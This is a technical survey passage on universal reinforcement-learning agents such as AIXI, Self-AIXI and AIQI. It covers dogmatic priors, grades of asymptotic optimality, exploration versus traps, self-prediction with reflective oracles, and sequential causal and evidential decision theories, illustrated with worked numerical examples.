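While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make identical predictions, so their weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$, whatever the agent perceives. Following $\pi$ is worth at least $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, which is more than $\varepsilon$. Any other action yields no reward under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

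With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any departure from its policy leads to zero reward forever, so it will keep to the policy even if it expects only 0.02 from it. Leike describes a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Guessing at random would earn 1/2 on average, but a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right and earns 1/3.

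The same change of prior can determine AIXI's behaviour for ever, but it would do little harm in passive prediction. In a version of the construction from Leike's thesis, no environment's weight falls by more than a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this raises the bound on a passive learner's wrong guesses about a fixed sequence by at most seven.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which every policy is optimal for an agent that counts only the first $m$ steps. The universal computer behind this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before passing them to a program, so every sequence of actions has the same predicted results.

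These priors are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal computer that would exclude them. According to Leike, Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, but the method did not produce a stable ranking. Requiring the computer to be simple relative to a reference computer leaves the same problem of choosing the reference. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory, meaning that it depends on the choice of universal computer.

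Planning depth affects the result too. Leike notes that an agent with a one-step horizon succeeds at sequence prediction because threats about later rewards cannot deter it.

Groups of agents can have the same problem. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. They prove that such agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium" if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the world and itself.

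How restrictive this general type of equilibrium is depends on which beliefs are possible. In the simpler case, where agents hold beliefs only about what follows from their actions, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium under suitable beliefs. Suppose each agent believes, correctly, that the others will go on as they do while it keeps to its own policy and, perhaps wrongly, that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from that policy. Every prediction the agents check then comes true, and none of them expects to gain by changing. The agents may go on earning 0.1 each even if any one of them could earn 1 by changing its policy. Such a set of policies would not be an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

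### Three grades of asymptotic optimality

Since AIXI's behaviour depends so much on its prior, Leike looks for a standard of good behaviour that doesn't depend on one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever two policies differ, some environment rewards the first policy's choice and punishes the second's. Averaging performance over environments requires a prior to weight them, and an AIXI with one prior can score close to the minimum under another. No policy can guarantee low regret in every environment, because some environments contain traps.

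That leaves asymptotic optimality. At each step, compare the value of the agent's policy with the best value available from the same history, both in the true environment. An agent is asymptotically optimal if this gap, $V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$, tends to zero in every environment of the class. The standard has three main grades:

- Strong: the gap tends to zero with probability one.
- In mean: the expected gap tends to zero. Large mistakes may recur for ever if they become less and less likely.
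- Weak: with probability one, the average gap over all steps so far tends to zero. Large mistakes may recur for ever if they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

AIXI fails all three in the general class, because in Orseau's second environment the gap stays at 1/2. It can succeed in narrower classes. Hutter proved that a Bayesian planner is strongly asymptotically optimal in finite Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable, provided that its effective horizon, the span of future time it cares about, grows without limit. The share of that time needed to explore the whole environment then shrinks toward zero. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent stuck even in these processes.

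In the general class, an agent has to keep exploring forever, in bursts as long as its effective horizon. For example, a room at the end of a corridor might give a high reward once it opens, which may happen on any day or never. The agent has to walk the whole corridor to check, and finding the room closed does not show that it will stay closed. Occasional random actions are not enough for such tasks. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random with probability $1/t$ may miss events that are visible only at very rare intervals.

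### Agents that explore more than reward justifies

A knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward. Orseau proposed one version that seeks surprising percepts, but noise distracts it. Orseau and colleagues proposed another that seeks information about which environment it is in. This version plans as AIXI does, but maximises the expected information gain over its horizon.

According to Leike, the information-seeking agent also learns off-policy, which means it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. It never uses that knowledge to earn reward. In the irreversible problem with $p=0.01$, it takes the untried action immediately, because the expected information from the result is 0.08 bits and the safe action reveals nothing.

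BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced, alternates between this agent and AIXI. With $\varepsilon_t$ as its falling threshold, it repeats the following procedure:

1. Work out the largest expected information gain over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, where $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ is the agent's effective horizon for $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_t$.
2. If the gain is above $\varepsilon_t$, follow the information-seeking policy for all of those steps.
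3. Otherwise, take one step of the policy that maximises expected reward.

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon never shrinks and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. Exploration becomes rarer because, with a suitable prior, the agent has only a finite amount of information left to gain. But if the horizon grows in proportion to $t$, each burst of exploration takes up a fixed share of the time elapsed, and no deterministic agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal.

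For example, the threshold $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/3}$ meets the condition under geometric discounting. If an agent with this threshold is 99 per cent sure that the untried action is a trap, it avoids the action until about step 1,900, then takes it when the threshold drops below 0.08 bits.

Thompson sampling explores because it acts on hypotheses drawn at random. In Leike's version, the agent draws an environment and follows that environment's best policy for a whole effective horizon before drawing again. Committing for that long lets it reach the end of the corridor.

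Leike proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, with no extra condition on the discount. He also gives an informal argument. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward and acts on it, the reward falls short and that environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may keep its weight when the agent acts on it, but it loses weight whenever the agent draws a better one and earns more than the first predicted. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent continues to make such draws.

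Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike's counterexample has a path that ends in a high reward in some environments but not in the true one. The agent has to keep checking the path, and each time, because it is committed to its plan, it goes one step further after it would have done better to turn back. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value at those moments is at least 0.045 below the optimal value, and those moments recur forever. Leike left open whether the agent is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal, but they cite earlier work instead of proving it.

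Inq is an agent whose chance of exploring depends on the information it expects to gain from bursts of exploration of different lengths. It is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so Inq has to randomise.

| Agent | Guarantee in computable environments | Condition on the discount | When it takes the untried action, if 99% sure it is a trap |
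|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None of the three grades | | Never |
| Information-seeking agent | Learns off-policy, but ignores reward | | At once |
| BayesExp | Weak | Horizon grows more slowly than time | About step 1,900, with the threshold above |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | None | On the 100th draw, on average |
| Inq | Strong | Geometric or similar | At some point, with probability one |

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even without traps. In another of Leike's examples, one lever always gives a reward slightly below 1, and one of $n$ other levers gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other levers before it finds the best one. With 100 other levers and a reward of 0.999 from the first, it loses about 50 units of reward over 100 steps. A Bayesian planner with a discount factor of 0.99 stays with the first lever and loses 0.1 over the same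 steps, but it never finds the best lever.

### Curiosity and traps

Every agent in the table except AIXI eventually takes an action it is 99 per cent sure is a trap. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for agents with strong or weak asymptotic optimality. They assume that no policy's value in the true environment ever approaches the maximum of 1, since an agent with near-perfect reward would not need to explore.

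Their theorem concerns events that are accessible infinitely often. This means that some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. The same holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the situation has to recur in a positive share of all time steps.

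The proof resembles Orseau's. Suppose the agent follows some policy from a recurring situation only five times. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until the agent follows the policy a sixth time, and then gives the maximum reward of 1 for ever. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it never makes the sixth attempt and never reaches the permanent reward, which contradicts strong optimality. So a strongly optimal agent must follow every computable policy from every recurring situation infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is about 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving all of them is zero.

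The only alternative is that the agent becomes unable to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because in the real world it would have lost many other abilities too. They give the example of mental hospitals, which treat even pens as dangerous.

An agent that falls into a trap, where every action earns zero, still satisfies the definition of asymptotic optimality, because its policy is as good as any other available from that point. Regret, however, compares the agent with one that avoided the trap. Leike shows that if the environment lets an agent recover from its mistakes and the discount function meets certain conditions, optimality in mean implies that regret per step tends to zero. The guarantee is therefore most useful in environments where exploration carries little danger.

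### Whether refusing to explore is a mistake

Cohen and colleagues conclude that it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges that exploring further isn't worth the risk. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something valuable.

The agent's own beliefs clearly favor refusing the untried action. When BayesExp takes it at step 1,900, it gives up a certain reward of 0.5 per step for an expected 0.01. An asymptotic guarantee does little to justify this loss, because it ignores any finite stretch of time, so an agent could do nothing for a million steps and still be asymptotically optimal.

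But the reply is only as good as the prior. The child had seen many things fall, and AIXI can also extrapolate from safe actions to a dangerous one, because it favours shorter programs. An agent with a dogmatic prior is equally confident without any such evidence. It cannot correct itself by studying safe cases, because the environment $\nu$ matches $\xi$ on everything the agent sees while it follows $\pi$. Both agents predict their own percepts well and both refuse to explore, so accurate predictions do not show that a refusal is well founded. Refusing is correct given the prior, but the prior needs a separate defence, which the theory does not yet provide.

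Orseau's example weakens the reply in another way. His agent stops because one more trial would use up nearly all the time it cares about, not because it is avoiding a permanent trap. It stops even though the reward it misses would last for ever.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more modest guarantee with Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee maximises expected reward when it acts for itself. The probability that it hands control to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. If Mentee's effective horizon is bounded, this probability tends to zero, and its performance in the limit at least matches the mentor's. The mentor must avoid the traps but need not be an expert.

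Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts for itself. If its prior gave the untried action a 60 per cent chance of yielding reward for ever, it would take that action for the expected reward. Watching the mentor avoid the action would not lower that probability, because Mentee keeps its beliefs about the mentor's policy independent of its beliefs about the environment.

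## Planning one step ahead with a prediction of one's own later actions

AIXI can stay wrong forever about an environment it does not explore, but it has no uncertainty about its own later actions, because its plan already includes them. A one-step planner chooses only its next action and predicts the later ones, so the value it assigns to an action depends partly on how well it expects to act afterwards.

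### Self-AIXI

The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead for a good move and train a neural network to predict the move that the search will choose. The network then guides later searches, so the program does not have to repeat all the work. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea with Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its future actions instead of searching over them as AIXI does.

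Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which is its self-model. After the agent takes action $a$, it multiplies the weight of each policy $\pi$ by $\pi(a\mid h)/\zeta(a\mid h)$. Percepts change the weights of the environments, and actions change the weights of the policies. The agent then chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),\qquad Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)=\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(hae)\big]$$

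The first term in the bracket is the immediate reward, and the second is the value of continuing as the self-model predicts. $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ takes an average over actions at every later step, whereas AIXI's optimal value takes a maximum.

This average can improve with experience. The agent chooses an action that it estimates to be at least as good as the average of the actions that the self-model predicted. That action becomes part of the history, and the self-model learns to predict better choices in future. Catt and colleagues describe the agent as predicting its own small improvements.

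Treating actions as evidence caused self-delusion in the prize-or-frog problem. Self-AIXI also treats its actions as evidence, but only about its own policy. It updates its weights on the environments only when a percept arrives, so picking a box does not make it surer of what the box contains.

This design is attractive because it needs less computation than a full search. Predicting the value of one's actual behaviour is also usually easier than working out the value of the best possible behaviour. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two. The results suggest that self-prediction can be a good use of limited computing power, but the experiments did not test whether the ideal agent would behave like AIXI in the long run.

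### Sink or swim

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example, suggested by a contributor called Diffractor, of how a one-step planner can go wrong. An agent wants to move from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.4 for staying, 1 for jumping into the water and swimming, and 0 for jumping in and sinking. It faces the same choice in every round, knows all the rewards, and considers only the reward of the current round. Its self-model has no information about what the agent does in the water, so it gives equal weight to every possible probability of swimming. The jump itself does not count as evidence about whether the agent will swim.

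At first the self-model gives swimming a probability of 1/2. Jumping is therefore worth 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 for not jumping, so the agent jumps. In the water, it gets a reward of 1 if it swims and 0 if it doesn't, so it swims. The self-model then gives swimming a probability of 2/3, which rises to 3/4 after a second crossing and to $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ crossings, or 99 per cent after 98.

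If the payment for staying is raised to 0.6, the agent stays, because jumping is still worth only 0.5 at the start. It never enters the water, so its self-model gets no evidence about what it would do there, and the prediction stays at 1/2 forever. An otherwise identical agent that had once fallen in by accident and crossed would value jumping at 2/3, which is more than 0.6, so it would cross in every later round.

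The agent in this example is uncertain only about its own behaviour. AIXI, with the same knowledge of the environment, would plan to jump and swim and would expect a reward of 1. A planner that chooses its next two actions would do the same, whatever its self-model predicts. The one-step planner would also swim if it jumped, so its doubt about itself is mistaken, but the doubt keeps it from jumping and finding this out.

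The outcome also depends on whether the agent treats the jump it is considering as evidence about its own policy. Suppose the self-model contains just two policies with equal weights. One jumps and swims, and the other stays on the island but would sink if it were in the water. Only the first policy ever jumps, so an agent that updates its self-model on the jump becomes certain that it would swim. It then jumps even if the reward for staying is 0.6. If it instead keeps the equal weights while comparing actions, it expects a reward of only 0.5 from jumping, so it stays.

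One formula in the 2023 paper keeps the old weights. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this is inconsistent with the rest of the 2023 paper and probably unintended. The recursive formula above updates the weights automatically because the history $hae$ includes the action $a$.

### Choosing k steps and predicting the rest

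An agent can choose its next few actions and predict only those that come later. Meulemans and colleagues define such planners for a single mixture $\rho$ over whole histories, which supplies both the self-model and the predictions of percepts. Unlike Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures, $\rho$ can also treat an action as evidence about the environment. The one-step and $k$-step values are

$$Q^{1}_{\rho}(h,a)=\sum_e\rho(e\mid h,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V_{\rho}(hae)\big]$$

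$$Q^{k}_{\rho}(h,a)=\sum_e\rho(e\mid h,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}_{\rho}(hae,a')\big]$$

Each use of the second formula adds one maximum. After $k$ actions the planner reaches $V_\rho$, the value of continuing as the self-model predicts.

An agent's effective planning horizon can grow beyond a fixed $k$ as its self-model learns. At first the agent plans $k$ steps ahead and relies on a poor self-model for the rest. Once the self-model has learned to predict the agent's choices, $V_\rho$ is the value of a policy that plans $k$ steps ahead. Planning $k$ steps and using this value for what follows gives the agent an effective horizon of $2k$. The self-model can then learn to predict these better choices, which lengthens the horizon again.

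For example, an agent walks along a corridor with a prize at the end. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the prize. At any place it can walk on or quit, and quitting ends the round without losing more points. The agent plans two steps ahead, and rounds begin at various distances from the prize. Its self-model initially assigns a probability of only 10 per cent to walking on at each place, and the agent updates this probability separately for each place.

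From two steps away, the agent can plan the whole walk, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points, so it walks to the prize. From four steps away, it can plan only as far as the place two steps from the prize. The self-model predicts that the agent will probably quit there, so reaching that place is worth about 0. Subtracting 2 points for the two steps makes the plan worth about −2, so the agent quits at once.

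After enough rounds that start nearby, the self-model predicts that the agent will walk on from two steps away. Being two steps away is now worth 8 points, so the plan from four steps away is worth 8 − 2 = 6, and the agent walks on from there too.

| What the self-model has learned | Greatest distance from which the agent walks to the prize |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 steps |
| It walks on from up to 2 steps away | 4 steps |
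| It walks on from up to 4 steps away | 6 steps |
| It walks on from up to 6 steps away | 8 steps |
| It walks on from up to 8 steps away | 9 steps |

In the last row, the limit comes from the prize's value, which a ten-step walk would cancel out.

The process depends on practice at short distances. If every round begins four steps from the prize, the agent quits every time. It never reaches the point two steps away, so its self-model never learns what it would do there. Planning more steps ahead would solve the problem in this corridor, but it would recur in a longer one.

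### An experiment is worth only what the agent expects to do with it

Uncertainty about its own later actions can also stop a one-step planner from experimenting. In the earlier choice, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 every time, and an untried action gives either 1 every time, with probability 0.1, or 0 every time. With ten steps left, AIXI tries the untried action, because doing so has an expected total reward of 5.05, compared with 5.00 for taking the safe action throughout.

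A one-step planner has to predict what it would do after the trial. Suppose that it expects to return to the safe action after a bad result. After a good result, it expects to switch to the better action for good with probability $s$, and otherwise to return to the safe one. The trial is then worth

$$0.1\,\big[1+9s+4.5\,(1-s)\big]+0.9\times4.5=4.60+0.45\,s$$

If the agent takes the safe action now and expects to continue with it, its total is 5.00, so it makes the trial only if $s$ is above 8/9. The trial is worth 4.83 when $s=1/2$. When $s=0$ it is worth 4.60, the same as for the planner that ignores its own future learning. The information is worth 0.45 to AIXI and $0.45\,s$ to the one-step planner, which counts the information's value only to the extent that it expects to use it.

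The agent would in fact use the information. After a good result, it would compare 1 with 0.5 at every step and take the better action, even if it still expected to go back to the safe one later. Like the swimmer, it expects too little of itself, and acting on this expectation keeps it from learning otherwise.

A longer horizon lowers the self-confidence that the trial requires. With $m$ steps left, the condition becomes $s>8/(m-1)$, which is 1/2 for 17 steps and 8 per cent for 101 steps. Choosing a few more actions in advance helps less than it did on the island. A planner that chooses $k$ of its ten actions makes the trial if $s$ is above $(9-k)/(10-k)$:

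| Actions the agent chooses in advance | Probability of switching for good that makes the trial worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 8/9 |
| 2 | above 7/8 |
| 5 | above 4/5 |
| 8 | above 1/2 |
| 10 | any |

The swimmer needed to plan only one more action, because its whole reward depended on that action. The benefit of the trial is spread over nine later steps, and each additional planned action secures the benefit from only one of them.

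### The claim that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI

The main theorem of Catt and colleagues states that such problems disappear in the long run. If the agent follows its own policy $\pi_S$ in any environment $\mu$ from its list, then

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_t)\big]\to 0\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Both values use the mixture $\xi$, so the theorem means that Self-AIXI eventually does about as well as AIXI would, judged by AIXI's beliefs.

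The proof has three steps. First, the self-model comes to predict the agent's actual actions, by the same argument that shows a mixture of environments converges. Second, once the self-model predicts these actions well, the best next action is hardly better than the one it predicted, so the gain from optimising a single step shrinks towards zero. The third step is to infer that if no single change of action can improve a policy by much, the policy must be close to the best overall.

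If no single change improves a policy at any possible history, the policy satisfies the equations for the optimal value and is therefore optimal. But the self-model becomes accurate only on the histories that the agent produces. According to its self-model, the swimmer who stays for 0.6 cannot gain from any single change, but its policy is not optimal.

The theorem therefore needs two premises. The self-model's list of policies must include the agent's own policy, or the self-model may never learn to predict it. The agent must also satisfy an off-policy condition, which limits how much worse its prospects can become after actions it does not take.

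Even with both premises, the theorem does not directly apply to reward in the true environment. To extend it, Catt and colleagues assume that $\xi$ also learns to predict what would happen if the agent switched to AIXI's policy. A Bayesian planner that never tries that policy is not guaranteed to learn this. An agent that converges to AIXI also inherits AIXI's failures, such as stopping its exploration too early.

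### An agent on its own list of policies

The first premise is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on the list. Suppose a designer leaves $\pi_S$ off the list, notices the omission and adds it. This changes the self-model and therefore the predicted later actions, which can change the action the agent chooses now. The agent may then follow a new policy that is also missing from the list.

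A mixture of environments $\xi$ does not have this problem. Adding $\xi$ to the list of environments and scaling down the other weights does not change the mixture, because the average of $\xi$ with itself is $\xi$.

Listing every computable policy does not solve the problem either. No computer program can find the best action with a mixture over all of them, so the resulting policy is not computable and the list leaves it out. Catt and colleagues acknowledged that their results require $\pi_S$ to be on the list, and left finding such a list to future work.

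Wyeth and colleagues solved this part of the problem with a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A program with access to the oracle can use it to check whether any program with the same access, including itself, produces a given output with a probability above some number.

The oracle avoids contradictions on such questions by answering at random when the probability equals the number in the question. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite answer would always be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither answer counts as wrong.

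The list now consists of all policies that programs with access to the oracle can compute. It includes Self-AIXI's own policy, because Self-AIXI can compare the values of its actions by querying the oracle and may choose at random when two actions are equally good. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for environments whose probabilities an ordinary program can calculate to any desired accuracy and for environments that use the oracle themselves.

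Reflective oracles are not practical, but some are limit-computable, meaning a program can find each answer if it may revise its guesses before settling. The construction shows that an agent can consistently include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues say they do not address the off-policy condition, which nobody had shown to hold for any combination of policy and environment lists.

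### The off-policy condition

Let $\Delta(h)$ be the shortfall at history $h$, meaning the difference between the best possible value and the value of continuing as the self-model predicts. In the form that the proof uses, the condition is that, after some time,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma$$

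The left side is the largest expected shortfall after any possible next action. The right side is the expected shortfall after the action the agent actually takes, plus an allowance of about 11 per cent when $\gamma=0.9$ and about 1 per cent when $\gamma=0.99$. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy".

If the condition holds, small gains from single changes imply a small shortfall overall. Let $\beta$ be an upper limit on the expected gain from optimising one step. The expected shortfall is then at most

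$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma\,(1+\alpha)}$$

which is about 18 times $\beta$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$. As the self-model improves, $\beta$ tends to zero and so does the shortfall.

The swimmer who stays for 0.6 does not meet the condition. After staying, the swimmer can gain nothing more in that round, so the shortfall is 0. After a jump, the best possible value is 1 and the value under the self-model is 1/2, so the shortfall is 1/2. No allowance $\alpha$ makes 1/2 smaller than a multiple of 0. The condition also fails if the agent always stays and values an endless series of such rounds with geometric discounting.

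Wyeth writes that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his island example, it amounts to the agent knowing that it would swim after jumping in, even though it has never jumped. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except for some exotic lists of environments. But the agent knows the island environment completely, and that environment is not exotic. The failure comes from the agent's self-model, so the conjecture would also have to exclude unfavourable lists or weights of policies.

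This problem can remain even when the agent's self-model includes its own policy. Suppose the self-model contains one policy that always stays but would swim if it were in the water. For each round, it also contains a policy that stays until that round, then jumps and sinks. When the agent considers jumping, the only policy in the self-model that would jump in that round is one that sinks. The agent therefore expects a reward of 0 from jumping and stays, even if the reward for staying is only 0.01. If the agent would swim once in the water, it follows the first policy exactly. The weight of that policy approaches 1, but the agent still misses a reward of 1 in every round.

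This list is artificial, so the example does not show how often the failure would occur with more natural lists. It does rule out a general theorem that assumes only a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues show that planners with any fixed $k$ converge to a planner that optimises over its whole future, but only under additional assumptions about the mixture.

Some later work leaves out the off-policy condition. For example, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) summarises the 2023 result as holding whenever the policy class and the prior over environments are sufficiently expressive.

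### Planning further ahead as time passes

One fix is to increase the number of planned steps, $k$, over time. This works under geometric discounting because the $k$-step formula uses the planner's self-model only after $k$ steps, when a fraction $\gamma^k$ of the total discount remains. The estimated value of an action is therefore at most $\gamma^k$ below its optimal value, however bad the self-model is.

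Each action the agent chooses is then within $\gamma^k$ of the best one. If the agent plans at least $k$ steps ahead from now on, these losses add up to at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent must plan 66 steps ahead to keep the total loss below 0.01. If $k$ grows without limit, the loss tends to zero on every history, and the agent needs neither the off-policy condition nor a good self-model.

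This guarantee is relative to the agent's beliefs about the environment, so it brings the agent close to AIXI but not necessarily to the best policy in the true environment. It also brings back most of the computation of a full search. With a good self-model, a shorter plan can still be enough in practice, but the guarantee no longer depends on the self-model.

### Acting at random now and then

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) keeps the one-step planner and adds random actions. At each step, its version of Self-AIXI picks an action uniformly at random with probability $\tau$, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

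On the island, the random actions solve the problem quickly. With $\tau=0.001$ and two actions, the agent that stays for 0.6 jumps by accident about once in 2,000 rounds. It then almost certainly swims, which raises the predicted chance of swimming to 2/3, so it jumps deliberately from the next round on.

The general proof uses the same idea. Every series of $L$ actions has a probability of at least $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^L$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of available actions, so a lasting false belief about what follows such a series would cause a lasting error in the agent's predictions of its actual history. For instance, a swimmer that jumps with probability 0.0005 and is wrong by 1/2 about what it does next has an error of 0.00025 in its predictions at the start of the round. If the true environment and the agent's policy are on their lists, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem implies that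 such errors tend to zero, so the false belief cannot last.

The argument covers series of any fixed length, and discounting makes everything beyond a certain length unimportant. Kim and Lee can therefore drop the off-policy condition and assume only the grain of truth, which reflective oracles can provide. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, a suitable $\tau$ ensures that, with probability one, the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

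No deterministic policy, including AIXI, meets this standard in all computable environments when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4. Self-AIXI was meant to imitate AIXI, but it gains this guarantee by taking random actions with a probability that never falls.

The guarantee gives no useful limit on how long the agent needs to learn. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the proof considers series of about 38 actions. With two actions to choose from and $\tau=0.001$, a particular series of this length may have a probability as low as about 10⁻¹²⁵ of occurring from a given step. The agent can learn much faster if one accidental action is enough to correct its self-model, as on the island, but the theorem gives no conditions for when this happens.

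Traps are a more serious objection, as they are for other agents that never stop exploring. Suppose one of two actions is always available and the agent is 99 per cent sure that this action is a trap. With the same $\tau$, the agent's chance of avoiding the action for 2,000 steps is only about 37 per cent. The swimmer explores to correct a mistake about itself, but exploring at random also leads an agent to try actions it has good reason to fear. Planning one more step would have solved the swimmer's problem without this risk.

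### Predicting reward without a model of the environment

Kim and Lee developed their proof for a different agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI). Self-AIXI predicts its own actions and the environment's percepts separately, then combines the two predictions to estimate each action's value. AIQI predicts that value directly. It is model-free, meaning it has no explicit model of the environment, and it does not simulate the future.

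Each of AIQI's hypotheses takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the return, which is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. The agent rounds returns to a fixed number of levels so that it has finitely many to predict. It takes a Bayesian average of its hypotheses' predictions and usually chooses the action with the highest expected return, but occasionally acts at random.

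The agent learns an action's return only $H$ steps later, so if it wrote every return into its history next to its action, the most recent ones would always be missing. AIQI therefore writes returns only at every $N$th step, with $N \ge H$, so that the last one is complete by the time the next prediction is due. It keeps $N$ predictors with staggered schedules, one for each position in the $N$-step cycle.

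For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires returns over 66 steps, at least 1,000 levels, a cycle of at least 104 steps, and random actions at most once in 1,000 steps. AIQI's value then eventually comes within 0.1 of the optimal value with probability one. The predictors must include the true probabilities of returns under AIQI's own policy, which depends on the predictors. Reflective oracles resolve this circularity, as they do for Self-AIXI.

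AIQI predicts returns that depend on how it will actually behave, without maximising over its later actions. It still approaches the optimum because each step improves on the behaviour it predicts, and its predictions then adjust to the improved behaviour.

AIQI does less well when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose it studies the records of a swimmer who sinks half the time. It learns that jumping in brings an average return of 0.5, so it stays on the island, where the return is 0.6. AIXI could learn from the same records that swimming always returns 1, and would plan to jump in and swim. Kim and Lee prove that for any random exploration rate and cycle length, there are environments in which AIXI learns to act optimally from another agent's history while AIQI remains clearly below the optimum.

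## How far an agent should plan over its own future actions

AIXI plans to jump into the water on the assumption that it will then swim, whereas a one-step planner predicts what it will do once it is in the water. AIXI may therefore rely on control that it does not have, and the one-step planner may doubt itself without reason. A planner must also settle whether an action it has planned but not yet taken is evidence about its environment.

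### Three rules for sequences of actions

AIXI's hypotheses take actions as inputs, so no action is evidence about the environment until its percept arrives. This changes if the agent's beliefs also cover where its own actions come from. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an agent that is part of its environment. A hidden state $s$ can influence both its actions and its percepts, and its model of the whole is

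$$\mu(s,h)=\mu(s)\prod_i \mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)\,\mu(e_i\mid s,h_i,a_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the history before step $i$. The factor $\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)$ is what the agent believes about its own behaviour.

Philosophers have two main theories of choice. In evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as if the agent had just learned that it will take that action. In causal decision theory, the agent treats the action as an intervention. Earlier work had focused on single decisions, and Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to agents that act repeatedly. For these agents, evidential theory has two versions, because the agent can condition on its next action alone or on its whole policy.

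Suppose the agent considers following a policy $\pi$ until a last step $m$. The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is then

$$V^{\text{action}}(h,a)=\sum_e \mu(e\mid h,a)\,\big[r+V^{\text{action}}(hae)\big]$$

$$V^{\text{policy}}(h,a)=\sum_e \mu(e\mid h,a,\pi_{\text{later}})\,\big[r+V^{\text{policy}}(hae)\big]$$

$$V^{\text{causal}}(h,a)=\sum_e \mu(e\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))\,\big[r+V^{\text{causal}}(hae)\big]$$

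Here $V(hae)$ is the value of taking the policy's action at that point, and $\pi_{\text{later}}$ is the event that the agent's later actions all match the policy. The formulas differ only in the probability of the next percept. All three agents are sequential planners because they look for a policy that takes the highest-valued action at every history.

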